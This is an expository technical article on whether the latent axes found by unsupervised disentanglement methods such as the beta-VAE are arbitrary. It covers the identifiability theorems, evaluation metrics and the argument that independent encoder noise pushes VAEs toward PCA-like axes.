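# How arbitrary are the dimensions that disentanglement methods find? The role of training data and method

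## What are disentangled dimensions, and in what sense could they be arbitrary?

Disentanglement is a goal in representation learning, the part of machine learning that turns inputs such as images into short lists of numbers that people or other programs can use. Each list is called a *representation*, or code, and each number in it is a *latent dimension*, or axis. In a disentangled representation, each latent dimension changes with one property of the data, such as the size of an object, and barely changes with the others. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) use roughly this definition in *β-VAE*, though Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no formal version of it is widely accepted. Most disentanglement methods are unsupervised, meaning that they receive images without labels.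 This raises the question of whether the data determined the axes they produce or whether different axes would have done just as well.

Burgess and Kim's *3D Shapes Dataset* (2018) is a convenient test case. Each image shows one object in a simple room, and six properties determine the whole image: floor colour, wall colour and object colour (10 hues each), object size (8 values), object shape (4 values) and camera angle (15 values from −30 to 30). These are the *generative factors*, the properties that somebody varied to produce the data. Each combination occurs once, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 × 8 × 4 × 15 = 480,000 images.

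An image of a large red ball on a green floor in front of a blue wall, stored as 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, takes 12,288 numbers. A disentangled code describes the same image with six numbers, one for each of these properties: floor colour, wall colour, object colour, object size, object shape and camera angle. In that order, the code might be (0.3, −0.4, −1.5, 1.0, 0.5, 0.2), where the values are invented and each scale centres on zero. If the ball were smaller, only the fourth number would change.

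We can mix two of these dimensions, size and wall colour, by replacing them with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. This rotates the two axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them.

| | Large ball | Small ball, same wall |
|---|---|---|
| Disentangled: size | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Disentangled: wall colour | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Entangled: first number | 0.42 | −0.99 |
| Entangled: second number | 0.99 | −0.42 |

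In the entangled code, both numbers change when only the ball shrinks, and neither represents size or wall colour alone. The code still contains all the information. For example, the sum of the two numbers divided by √2 is exactly the size. A program that reads the whole code therefore gains little from using one version over the other.

A person has a reason to prefer dimensions that each stand for one property. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model stand for, often by picking one dimension, looking at which inputs change it, and naming it. If the dimension blends size and wall colour, the name will be wrong, and so will any conclusion someone draws from watching or editing that dimension alone.

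### The beta-VAE

Most unsupervised disentanglement methods build on the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a pair of neural networks that train together. The first network, the *encoder*, takes an image and outputs two numbers for each latent dimension $j$: a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$. The code is the mean plus random noise of that spread,

$$z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\,\varepsilon_j,$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The second network, the *decoder*, takes the noisy code and outputs an image. The *latent space* is the space of all possible codes. Locatello and colleagues gave every model in their study ten latent dimensions, so each image became a small cloud in a ten-dimensional space, and the usual practice after training is to drop the noise and treat the centre of the cloud as the representation.

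Training adjusts both networks to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. Higgins and colleagues introduced the loss of the beta-VAE, which Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, write in a form that a computer can evaluate directly. For a single image $x$ it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\lVert \mathrm{Dec}(z) - x \rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} \;+\; \beta \cdot \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\right)}_{\text{KL term}},$$

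and training minimises the average over all images.

The reconstruction term is the squared difference between the rebuilt image and the original, summed over all pixels. It is small when the code contains enough information to rebuild the image accurately.

The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) compares the cloud for each image with a standard normal distribution. It is zero when every $\mu_j$ is 0 and every $\sigma_j$ is 1. The code is then pure noise with the same distribution for every image, so it carries no information about the image. To send information through dimension $j$, the encoder has to move the means of different images apart or shrink the noise, and both raise the term. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats the term as an upper bound on how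 much information the code can carry about each image. For example, a dimension with $\mu_j = 2$ and $\sigma_j = 0.1$ adds about 3.8 units to the term for that image, while an unused dimension adds nothing.

The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes the information each dimension carries. At $\beta = 1$ the model is an ordinary VAE. At $\beta = 4$ using the dimension in the example adds about 15 units to the loss, so it helps only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than that. Higgins and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each dataset: 5 for images of chairs, 20 for computer-generated faces, and 250 for photographs of celebrities. High values tend to blur the reconstructions, because encoding fine detail adds a large penalty. They hypothesized that a tight limit on information, together with a target distribution whose dimensions are independent, would push the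 model towards one factor per dimension. This would be a side effect of training, since no term in the loss contains a label or a factor.

### Looking at one dimension at a time

Researchers use a *latent traversal* as the standard way to find out what a latent dimension does. They encode a seed image, move one latent dimension step by step from −3 to 3 (a range that contains nearly all of a standard normal distribution) while holding the others fixed, and decode each step into an image. If the ball grows from image to image and nothing else changes, the dimension encodes size.

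Burgess and colleagues used traversals on very simple images, each showing a blurry white blob on a black canvas. The images varied in two factors, the blob's horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread these factors over four latent dimensions, and at some points along a traversal a tiny step made the blob jump or produced two blobs. A beta-VAE with $\beta = 150$ used two dimensions, and small steps moved the blob only slightly. On celebrity photographs, Higgins and colleagues found that a dimension of the ordinary VAE that turned the head also changed the person's emotion, glasses and gender, whereas their beta-VAE had a dimension that changed only the head angle.

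Traversals depend on the seed image, which is why published figures usually repeat them for several. They also depend on the viewer, who has to decide by eye whether "nothing else" changed. Measuring disentanglement with a number requires data whose factors are on record, and that explains why the field leans so heavily on a few artificial datasets:

- **dSprites**: white squares, ellipses and hearts on black, which vary in shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position (737,280 images). Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, describe it as a unit test for disentanglement.
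- **3D Shapes**: the room with one object and six factors.
- **Cars3D**: 17,568 computer-drawn cars with three factors, among them the car model and its rotation.
- **SmallNORB**: 48,600 images of 50 toys (animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars) under different lighting, camera elevations and viewing angles.
- **MPI3D**: a robot arm holding an object, with seven factors: the object's colour, shape and size, camera height, background colour and two joint angles. It comes in a simple simulation, a realistic simulation and a set of real camera images, each with over a million images.
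- **CelebA**: photographs of celebrities' faces.

CelebA is the only one of these datasets in which nobody controlled what varied. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), which introduced MPI3D, notes that CelebA therefore allows only qualitative evaluation. The makers of the artificial datasets combined the factors freely, so knowing the wall colour in 3D Shapes doesn't help predict the object's size, whereas factors in photographs are rarely this independent.

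### Scoring a code against known factors

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the *mutual information gap* (MIG). The mutual information $I(z_j; v_k)$ is the amount by which knowing latent dimension $z_j$ reduces uncertainty about factor $v_k$. For each factor, MIG takes the most informative dimension, subtracts the runner-up, and divides by the factor's total uncertainty, its entropy $H(v_k)$:

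$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{H(v_k)}\left( I(z_{j(k)}; v_k) - \max_{j \neq j(k)} I(z_j; v_k) \right).$$

Here $K$ is the number of factors and $j(k)$ is the dimension that carries the most information about factor $k$. The result lies between 0 and 1. Wall colour in 3D Shapes has ten equally frequent values, so its entropy is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. If one dimension carries 2.0 units of information about it and the next best carries 0.3, wall colour contributes (2.0 − 0.3)/2.3 ≈ 0.74. If a rotation spreads the information so that the top two dimensions carry 0.9 each, wall colour contributes 0.

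Chen and colleagues subtract the mutual information of the second most informative dimension to penalize both rotated axes and needless duplicates, so a low score could reflect either fault. MIG does not penalize a single dimension for encoding two factors if no other dimension is informative about either. Scores from different papers are also not strictly comparable, because implementations differ. Chen and colleagues computed MIG from the noisy codes over the full dataset, while Locatello and colleagues used the mean codes of 10,000 images, with the values sorted into 20 bins.

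*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) introduced the other common score, DCI disentanglement, which measures how far each latent dimension is useful for predicting only one factor. A dimension scores 1 if it helps predict a single factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Completeness measures whether one dimension suffices for each factor, and informativeness measures how well the whole code predicts the factors. The disentanglement score depends on the predictor as well as the code. In the paper, the same beta-VAE scored 0.66 with a linear predictor and 0.90 with a random forest, a more flexible method built from decision trees.

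### Three senses of "arbitrary"

Suppose two people train the same model on 3D Shapes with different random seeds. In one run dimension 2 encodes size, with large objects at the positive end. In the other it is dimension 7, large objects sit at the negative end, and the scale is stretched. These differences are arbitrary in the sense that nothing in the data settles them, and they do no harm, because a traversal shows a growing or shrinking object either way. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, state the allowance precisely: a code $c$ identifies the factors $z$ up to permutation and element-wise reparametrisation if

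$$c_j = h_j\big(z_{\pi(j)}\big) \quad \text{for every } j,$$

where $\pi$ reorders the factors and each $h_j$ is an invertible function of one variable, such as a change of sign or scale. When researchers call a representation *identifiable*, they mean that the data and their stated assumptions determine it up to harmless changes of this sort. Call this freedom *relabelling*.

*Mixing*, where each $c_j$ depends on several factors at once, is the serious case. The rotated size and wall colour above are an example. Eastwood and colleagues consider a code that mixes all the factors linearly and evenly. A linear predictor recovers every factor from it perfectly, but the code's disentanglement score is 0, the worst possible. Making the dimensions statistically independent does not prevent mixing. Higgins and colleagues note that principal component analysis (PCA, which finds orthogonal directions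 of greatest variance) and independent component analysis (ICA, which looks for statistically independent directions) readily give independent dimensions that generally do not line up with the factors. Eastwood and Williams describe a case where the right axes cannot be recovered. If the data depend on a linear combination of factors whose joint distribution is the same in every direction, any rotation of the axes fits equally well. Locatello and colleagues proved a much more general result, that unlabelled data cannot rule out mixing without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

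Relabelling and mixing are both judged against a list of factors that is taken to be correct. The third sense of "arbitrary" concerns the choice of that list. Burgess and Kim describe the colour of an object by one number, its hue. Eastwood and Williams, who tested their scores on rendered teapots, described colour by three numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue. The same model, with one dimension for hue, would match the first list and look entangled against the second. Rotation causes a similar difficulty because an angle returns to its starting value after a full turn, which a single number on a line cannot do without a jump. Eastwood and Williams found models encoding a teapot's angle in several dimensions that resembled its sine and cosine. The completeness score counts this as a fault, although a mathematician might choose to write an angle the same way.

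In practice, mixing and a rival list can be hard to tell apart. If the two position axes of dSprites are rotated by 45 degrees, the code measures position along the two diagonals of the image. This counts as mixing under the official labels, and MIG drops, but diagonals locate a shape on a canvas as well as rows and columns do. The blend of size and wall colour can't be defended in this way, or at least nobody has a use for it. Faces are harder to judge, because CelebA has no recorded list of generative factors to check against. Higgins and colleagues report that their beta-VAE discovered a factor in CelebA that runs from an elderly man to a younger woman, which most people would describe as age and gender on a single axis.

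## Can unlabelled data alone determine the axes?

A better method than the beta-VAE might have split the age-and-gender axis in CelebA into two, but there is a limit to what any method can do with unlabelled images. Locatello and colleagues proved that for every set of independent factors that could have produced the images, infinitely many other sets could also have produced them, and these mix all the original factors together.

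The proof treats a dataset as the output of a *generative model*, a two-step process that produces data. It first randomly draws the factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, such as an object's size and the wall's hue, then turns them into an observation $x$, such as an image.

### The theorem

Theorem 1 applies to any $d > 1$ continuous factors that vary independently of each other, so that their joint density is a product, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. For any such factors there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ that turn them into $d$ new numbers with two properties:

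$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } u,$$

$$P(z \le u) = P(f(z) \le u) \quad \text{for every } u.$$

The first line means that a small change in any one factor changes all of the new numbers, except perhaps on a set of points with probability zero. Locatello and colleagues then call $z$ and $f(z)$ completely entangled. The second line means that the new numbers have the same joint distribution as the factors, so they are also independent of each other.

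We can now write down two recipes for the same images. The first draws $z$ and renders an image from it. The second draws $\hat z$ from the same distribution, computes $z = f^{-1}(\hat z)$, and renders the image from $z$ as before. Both recipes produce every image with the same probability, but the first has $z$ as its factors and the second has $\hat z$. If a code has one dimension for each number in $z$, each of its dimensions depends on every number in $\hat z$. A method that receives only images gets the same input from both recipes, so it cannot determine which factors to disentangle, and its code is entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets of factors.

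Collecting more images doesn't help determine the axes. More images give a better estimate of how often each kind of image occurs, but the two recipes produce the same frequencies. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple method that copies the labels of the most similar examples converges on the right answer as the data grow.

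### A rotation that leaves no trace

The easiest case to check by hand has two Gaussian factors. Let $a$ be an object's size and $b$ the hue of the wall, both independent and standard normal, and set

$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt 2}.$$

This is the same mix of size and wall colour as in the earlier table. Both $u$ and $v$ are sums of independent normal variables, so they are normal, and each has variance $(1+1)/2 = 1$. Their covariance is $(\mathrm{Var}(a) - \mathrm{Var}(b))/2 = 0$, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So $u$ and $v$ are two independent standard normals, like $a$ and $b$. But if the size grows by 1 and the wall colour stays the same, $u$ and $v$ both grow by 0.71.

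The joint density shows why this works:

$$p(a,b) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(a^2+b^2)/2}.$$

The joint density of $a$ and $b$ depends only on the distance from the origin, which is the same for $(u, v)$ because $u^2 + v^2 = a^2 + b^2$. A scatter plot of many $(a, b)$ pairs is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. No image could therefore disprove the belief that $u$ and $v$ are the real factors of the room.

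Statisticians met this problem long before disentanglement, in factor analysis, which explains a set of measurements as linear mixtures of a few hidden Gaussian variables. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain it by counting equations and unknowns. Apart from its mean, a Gaussian distribution is determined by its variances and covariances. Six measurements have 21 of these, while a matrix that mixes six hidden variables into six measurements has 36 unknown entries. The 15 missing equations correspond to the 15 angles of a rotation in six dimensions. They add that popular deep generative models, including VAEs, also tend to start from independent Gaussian variables. The distribution that a VAE's hidden variables are trained to match therefore gives no reason to prefer one rotation over another.

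### Non-Gaussian factors and linear mixing

For linear mixtures, the ambiguity comes from the unusual symmetry of the Gaussian distribution. Uniform factors lack this symmetry. Suppose a white square appears on a black canvas, and its horizontal and vertical positions are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Plotted on a graph, many such positions fill a square evenly. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, they fill a diamond. When the first rotated coordinate is at its maximum, the point is at a corner of the diamond, so the second coordinate can have only one value. The rotated coordinates are therefore dependent, and anyone who knows that the true factors are independent can reject them.

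ICA uses this kind of evidence. It assumes that the data are a linear mixture $x = As$ of independent sources $s$, with an unknown matrix $A$. The main result is that non-Gaussian sources are identifiable. Comon's 1994 paper made this well known, although Hyvärinen and colleagues credit the proof to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) treats Gaussian sources as the one important exception, for the reason in the last example. A single Gaussian source among the others does not prevent identification, because a rotation that leaves the data's distribution unchanged needs at least two.

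In practice, ICA algorithms often search for the directions in which the data look least Gaussian. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so undoing the mixing makes the data look less Gaussian. Excess kurtosis, one measure of the difference from a Gaussian, is 0 for a Gaussian variable, −1.2 for a uniform one, and −0.6 for the sum of two independent uniform variables with the same range.

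### Why this fails for nonlinear mixing

The step from size, hue and position to pixels is not linear, and a method for images has to allow for this. Once it does, there are more ways to hide a rotation. We can treat the two positions of the white square as follows:

1. Stretch each position separately so that it becomes standard normal. The function that does this is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. It sends 0.84 to about 0.99 and 0.50 to 0.
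2. Replace the two normal values with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, as in the Gaussian example.
3. Squeeze each result back to the range from 0 to 1 with the normal cumulative distribution function.

| Position of the square | After step 1 | After step 2 | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.84, 0.50) | (0.99, 0.00) | (0.70, 0.70) | (0.76, 0.76) |
| (0.16, 0.50) | (−0.99, 0.00) | (−0.70, −0.70) | (0.24, 0.24) |
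| (0.84, 0.84) | (0.99, 0.99) | (1.41, 0.00) | (0.92, 0.50) |

The first two rows differ only in horizontal position, but both numbers of the new code fall from 0.76 to 0.24. The first and third rows differ only in vertical position, and both numbers change there too. The two numbers are still uniform and independent, because step 1 gives two independent standard normals, step 2 keeps them independent and standard normal, and step 3 turns each into a uniform variable without involving the other. A plot of many new codes therefore fills the square evenly, as the true positions do, and doesn't show the diamond that revealed the linear rotation. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) makes the similar general point that a function acting on each source separately can make any source Gaussian, so the non-Gaussianity that linear ICA relies on no longer helps.

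The proof of Theorem 1 follows the same steps for factors of any distribution and in any number. Let $g$ turn each factor into a uniform variable (by replacing each value with the probability of a value at most that large), let $h$ turn uniform variables into normal ones, and let $A$ be a matrix that rotates or reflects the space and has no zero entries. Then

$$f(u) = g^{-1}\Big(h^{-1}\big(A\,h(g(u))\big)\Big)$$

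has both of the required properties. Since $A$ has no zero entries, every factor leaks into every new number. To get infinitely many such matrices, Locatello and colleagues take $A = I - 2ww^{\top}$, where the first entry of the vector $w$ is $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and every other entry is $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/(d-1)}$. Each $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5 gives a different entangled code. With two factors, $\alpha \approx 0.146$ gives the sum and difference from the examples above, apart from order and sign.

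The theorem doesn't cover 3D Shapes, whose factors take only a few values each and so have no density, but a simpler construction works there. Let $F$ and $W$ be the floor and wall hues, each numbered from 0 to 9. Each image's two hues can then be described by the last digit of $F + W$ and the last digit of $F + 2W$. Each of the 100 pairs of hues gives a different pair of digits, and the dataset contains every combination equally often, so the two digits are uniform and independent, like the hues themselves. But moving either hue by one step changes both digits.

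### How much of this was new

Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that nonlinear ICA has no unique solution when the data are independent draws from one distribution, with no order in time or other structure. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes two general ways to construct false solutions, one of which is to transform the sources so that they are mixed but keep the same distribution, as the three steps above do.

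The other is the Darmois construction, which starts from the observations. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two measurements, each an unknown mixture of two sources. The construction replaces $x_1$ with its rank among all values of $x_1$, on a scale from 0 to 1. It replaces $x_2$ with its rank, on the same scale, among only the cases that have the same $x_1$. The two ranks are uniform and independent, so they look like a pair of recovered sources. But the first is $x_1$ on a different scale, so it is still a mixture. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) emphasizes that finding independent components and finding the original sources are different problems when the mixing is nonlinear.

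Locatello (2021) explains in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* that his theorem, unlike the 1999 result, allows the second step of the recipe to be random and the observations to have more dimensions than the factors, as images do. More importantly, it shows that the rival solutions are completely entangled with each other. The 1999 result established only that there were many solutions, which might have differed in some way that is harmless for somebody reading the axes.

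### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 shows that any generative model has entangled alternatives, but it does not show which of them a particular method will find. The two recipes for the white square produce identical images, but the second has to undo a warped rotation before it can draw anything. A neural network might learn the first more easily, or the loss might favour it. The proof does not rule this out, because it compares recipes only by the data they produce.

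Locatello and colleagues read their own theorem in this way. They write that unsupervised disentanglement is not necessarily impossible in practice, since real data may have structure that a method can exploit. They conclude that success requires inductive biases in both the method and the data. The method must favour some solutions over others, and the data must be such that the favoured solutions match the true factors. A strong preference in the method is not enough, because the same preference can lead to the right axes on one dataset and the wrong ones on another. They trained more than 12,000 models to test whether existing methods have suitable biases.

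The theorem also assumes that the factors are independent, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for dependent ones. Dropping independence removes one of the few clues to the axes. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) illustrates this with the position of a ball on a field. One can describe it by two distances along the sides or by a distance and an angle from the centre. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on the field, independence favours the distances along the sides when the field is rectangular, and the distance and angle when it is round. Without the independence assumption, neither description has a statistical advantage.

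### Is the theorem too general to matter?

Some researchers think the word "impossible" has discouraged people more than it should. In *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) argue that disentanglement is provably possible in some realistic settings if the factors are non-Gaussian and one very general assumption holds. The assumption is *local isometry*, which means that a small step of a given length in the factors always changes the image by that same amount, whatever the direction of the step. Simon and colleagues present their results as a challenge to "the prevailing impossibility claims". They mainly require that different factors change the image in perpendicular directions in pixel space and that all combinations of factor values can occur.

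The white square shows how such assumptions get around the theorem. Horan and colleagues use the same example and note that the map from the square's position to its image satisfies local isometry, so moving the square sideways and moving it up change the image in perpendicular directions. At the point (0.76, 0.76) in the entangled code, a small increase in the first number moves the square right and up, at about 59 degrees to the horizontal, and a small increase in the second moves it right and down at the same angle. These directions are 117 degrees apart, not 90, so both assumptions rule out the entangled code.

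Both papers are consistent with Theorem 1, because each adds an assumption about how factors become images, which is the sort of bias that Locatello and colleagues said was necessary. The disagreement is over how often such an assumption holds. Horan and colleagues have some evidence for their assumption. They used an image generator to make eight sets of realistic pictures with two known factors each, such as a cat's pose and fur colour, and their method recovered the factors in all eight. The ordinary autoencoders they tried, which they did not tune exhaustively, did no better than PCA. But they concede that a locally isometric description exists, at least approximately, for any smooth family of images. Their guarantee requires this description to match the factors that people want, up to linear mixing and changes of scale, and unlabelled images cannot confirm that it does.

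Experiments by Simon and colleagues also suggest that the problem the theorem describes arises in practice. They trained 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that learn the probability distribution of a dataset, on artificial data with three, six or nine known factors. Some flows had a penalty that favoured perpendicular directions, and the others did not. All fitted the data about equally well, but the flows without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it often recovered them almost perfectly.

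## Why do variational autoencoders often find meaningful axes anyway?

Despite Theorem 1, beta-VAEs often separate the factors well. Zietlow and colleagues trained ten of them on 3D Shapes with different random seeds and measured an average MIG of 0.60. Plain autoencoders, which have no noise and no KL term, scored 0.06.

This is puzzling, because the mathematical objective behind the VAE has no preference between rotations of the latent space. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, show this by taking any encoder and decoder and inserting a rotation matrix $U$ between them:

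$$\mathrm{Enc}_U(x) = U\,\mathrm{Enc}(x), \qquad \mathrm{Dec}_U(z) = \mathrm{Dec}(U^{\top} z).$$

The new decoder undoes the rotation first, so the reconstructions stay the same. The KL term doesn't change either, because a standard normal distribution is the same in every direction. A code with separate dimensions for size and wall colour therefore has the same loss as one that blends them.

But this argument assumes that the encoder can produce the rotated clouds, and the encoders people train usually can't. They output one spread $\sigma_j$ for each latent dimension and draw the noise for each dimension independently, so every cloud is an ellipsoid whose axes run parallel to the latent axes. If we rotate a long, thin cloud by 45 degrees, the noise in one dimension becomes correlated with the noise in another. These encoders can't produce such a cloud because their covariance matrix must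 be *diagonal*, with zeros everywhere off the diagonal. Rolínek and colleagues assume that the designers of the VAE chose diagonal matrices mainly because they are easy to compute with, which explains the words "by accident" in their title.

### Capacity and locality

A year earlier, Burgess and colleagues had suspected that the independent noise was responsible. They described two pressures on a beta-VAE. The first arises when the clouds of two images overlap, because the decoder then sometimes receives a code from one image and reconstructs the other. The error is small if the two images look alike, so training tends to give similar images nearby codes. Burgess and colleagues call this locality, and they note that it does not determine the axes by itself, since the axes could still rotate relative to the factors.

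The second pressure comes from differences in how much each factor affects the pixels. If a model reconstructs a dSprites shape a few pixels away from its true position, the error is large. Other factors affect the pixels less, so a model with limited capacity should encode position precisely and allow more noise in the other factors. When the noise is independent across latent dimensions, the model can give two factors different amounts of noise only if it encodes them on different dimensions.

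To see how much the factors differ, Burgess and colleagues trained a simplified model that received the true factors of dSprites and learned how much noise to add to each before decoding. During training they raised the total information in the code from 0.5 to 25 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Below 5 nats the model encoded only horizontal and vertical position, in equal amounts. Size began to appear at about 6 nats, and the reconstructions had the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8. This supports the claim that the factors differ in importance, but it doesn't show that a VAE would discover them, because this model received them as input.

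### How independent noise favours some axes

Rolínek and colleagues turned the hypothesis into a mathematical argument. It starts from a pattern that practitioners know well: a trained VAE uses some latent dimensions and fills the others with pure noise, which the decoder ignores. In the dimensions it uses, $\sigma_j^2$ is far below 1, so it is negligible next to $-\log \sigma_j^2$, and the KL term is approximately

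$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\right).$$

In their experiments, this approximation stayed within 3% of the exact value for at least the last 90% of training.

Rotating the mean codes does not change the sum of the $\mu_j^2$. So if we hold the KL term fixed, the sum of the $\log \sigma_j^2$ is also fixed, and so is the product of the spreads $\sigma_j$. The encoder can then reduce the noise in one dimension only by increasing it in another.

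The next step is to work out how much damage the noise does to the reconstruction. Let $c_j$ be the change in the image when latent dimension $j$ increases by a small amount, per unit of that increase. These vectors are the columns of the decoder's *Jacobian*, its matrix of first derivatives. For small, independent noise, the average squared error that the noise adds is

$$\sum_j \sigma_j^2 \lVert c_j \rVert^2.$$

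With a fixed product of spreads, this sum is smallest when all its terms are equal. Dimensions with a strong effect on the image then receive little noise, and dimensions with a weak effect receive more. If $d$ is the number of dimensions in use, the smallest possible value is

$$d\,\Big(\prod_j \sigma_j^2 \lVert c_j \rVert^2\Big)^{1/d}.$$

Since the product of the spreads is fixed, only the product of the column lengths can change. Rotating the latent space changes these lengths but not the volume of the box whose edges are the columns. The product of the lengths is never smaller than this volume, and equals it only when the columns are perpendicular. The noise therefore does the least damage when different latent dimensions change the image in perpendicular directions.

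Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer assume that the true factors have this same property. If the factors do have it and differ in how strongly they affect the pixels, the noise favours axes that match them.

### An example with two latent dimensions

Rolínek and colleagues illustrate the argument with a decoder that turns two latent numbers into three outputs, which we can think of as pixels:

$$(x, y) \mapsto (4x + y,\; -3x + y,\; 5x - y).$$

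The columns are $(4, -3, 5)$ and $(1, 1, -1)$, with squared lengths 50 and 3, so the noise adds an average error of $50\sigma_x^2 + 3\sigma_y^2$. For a fixed product $\sigma_x \sigma_y$, the error is smallest when $\sigma_x$ is about a quarter of $\sigma_y$. Its minimum is $2\sqrt{50 \cdot 3} \approx 24.5$ times the product.

If we rotate the latent space by 45 degrees and let the decoder undo the rotation, the squared lengths become 30.5 and 22.5. Both dimensions now strongly affect the pixels, so the encoder has to encode both precisely, and the smallest error is 52.4 times $\sigma_x\sigma_y$. To get the error back to what it was before the rotation, 24.5 times the original product, the encoder would have to shrink $\sigma_x\sigma_y$ by a factor of 2.14, which adds about 0.76 nats to the KL term for every image.

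| Latent axes | Squared column lengths | Smallest noise error, divided by $\sigma_x\sigma_y$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ and $y$ | 50 and 3 | 24.5 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 30.5 and 22.5 | 52.4 |
| Rotated by about 5 degrees | 50.3 and 2.7 | 23.2 |

The last row shows the best possible rotation. The columns for $x$ and $y$ are about 109 degrees apart, not quite perpendicular, and a turn of about 5 degrees corrects this. If $x$ were the size of an object and $y$ the colour of the wall, the best "size" axis would also shift the wall colour by about 0.08 units for each unit of size. The calculation depends only on how strongly $x$ and $y$ change the pixels and in which directions, not on which properties a person would name.

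### The connection to PCA

PCA also chooses perpendicular directions, ordered by how much variance they explain. The decoder of a real VAE is nonlinear, so its columns differ from image to image, and the argument applies around each image separately. Rolínek and colleagues therefore describe the VAE as performing local PCA. Their proof, which they call "mildly indirect", covers a simplified training problem that holds the other parts of the loss fixed and minimises the logarithm of the noise error. They show that every local optimum of this problem is a global optimum, and that the columns are perpendicular at every image.

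They also looked for principal components in CelebA by sorting the latent dimensions of a beta-VAE from least to most noise and moving an average face along the first five. Classical PCA on face photographs mostly finds differences in lighting and brightness, but these nonlinear components also captured semantic features.

In 2021 the same three researchers described their earlier argument as technically incomplete, because perpendicular columns do not always determine the axes. Suppose the data are points on a plane whose horizontal and vertical coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1. One encoder measures each point along the horizontal and vertical directions, and another measures it along the two diagonals. Both rescale their measurements to variance 1, which the KL term favours. The corresponding decoders both have perpendicular columns and can reconstruct every point exactly.

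The noise error still differs between them. In the first case the squared column lengths are 4 and 1, so the smallest error is $2\sqrt{4 \cdot 1} = 4$ times the product of the spreads. In the second case both squared lengths are 2.5, the variance along each diagonal, so the smallest error is 5 times the product. Zietlow and colleagues proved more generally that when the encoder and decoder are linear and the noise levels differ between dimensions, the noise error is smallest when the dimensions align with the principal components. They regard this as an intuition for nonlinear models, not a proof.

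Other researchers reached the linear result by a different route. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, showed that a linear VAE identifies the individual principal components, whereas a plain linear autoencoder finds only the space that they span. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, gives a short explanation. The best linear decoders for a dataset differ from each other only by a rotation $R$ of the latent space, and each has an ideal noise covariance

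$$\Sigma = s^2 R^{\top} \Lambda^{-1} R,$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the noise in the pixels and $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of the variances along the principal components. If these variances are all different, $\Sigma$ is diagonal only when $R$ reorders the axes or flips their signs. An encoder with independent noise can therefore only reach the best loss if its axes are the principal components.

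In a nonlinear VAE, the local and global directions of variance can differ. Zietlow and colleagues demonstrated this with a cloud of points made of many small clusters. A linear VAE aligned its axes with the overall shape of the cloud, as PCA did, while a nonlinear VAE aligned its axes with the orientation of the clusters. They later used this sensitivity to disrupt the axes with small changes to the training images.

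### Allowing correlated noise

If independent noise causes the alignment, then allowing correlated noise should remove it. Rolínek and colleagues tested this with a version of the beta-VAE whose encoder outputs a full covariance matrix, so its clouds can lie at any angle. This version has the same information penalty as the ordinary beta-VAE. They measured disentanglement with a variant of MIG that replaces mutual information with how well each latent dimension predicts a factor. They also measured how far the local directions of variance in the latent space were from the latent axes, where 0 means perfect alignment.

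| Model on dSprites | Disentanglement score | Distance from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.21 ± 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Beta-VAE with correlated noise | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 1.73 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 1.62 |

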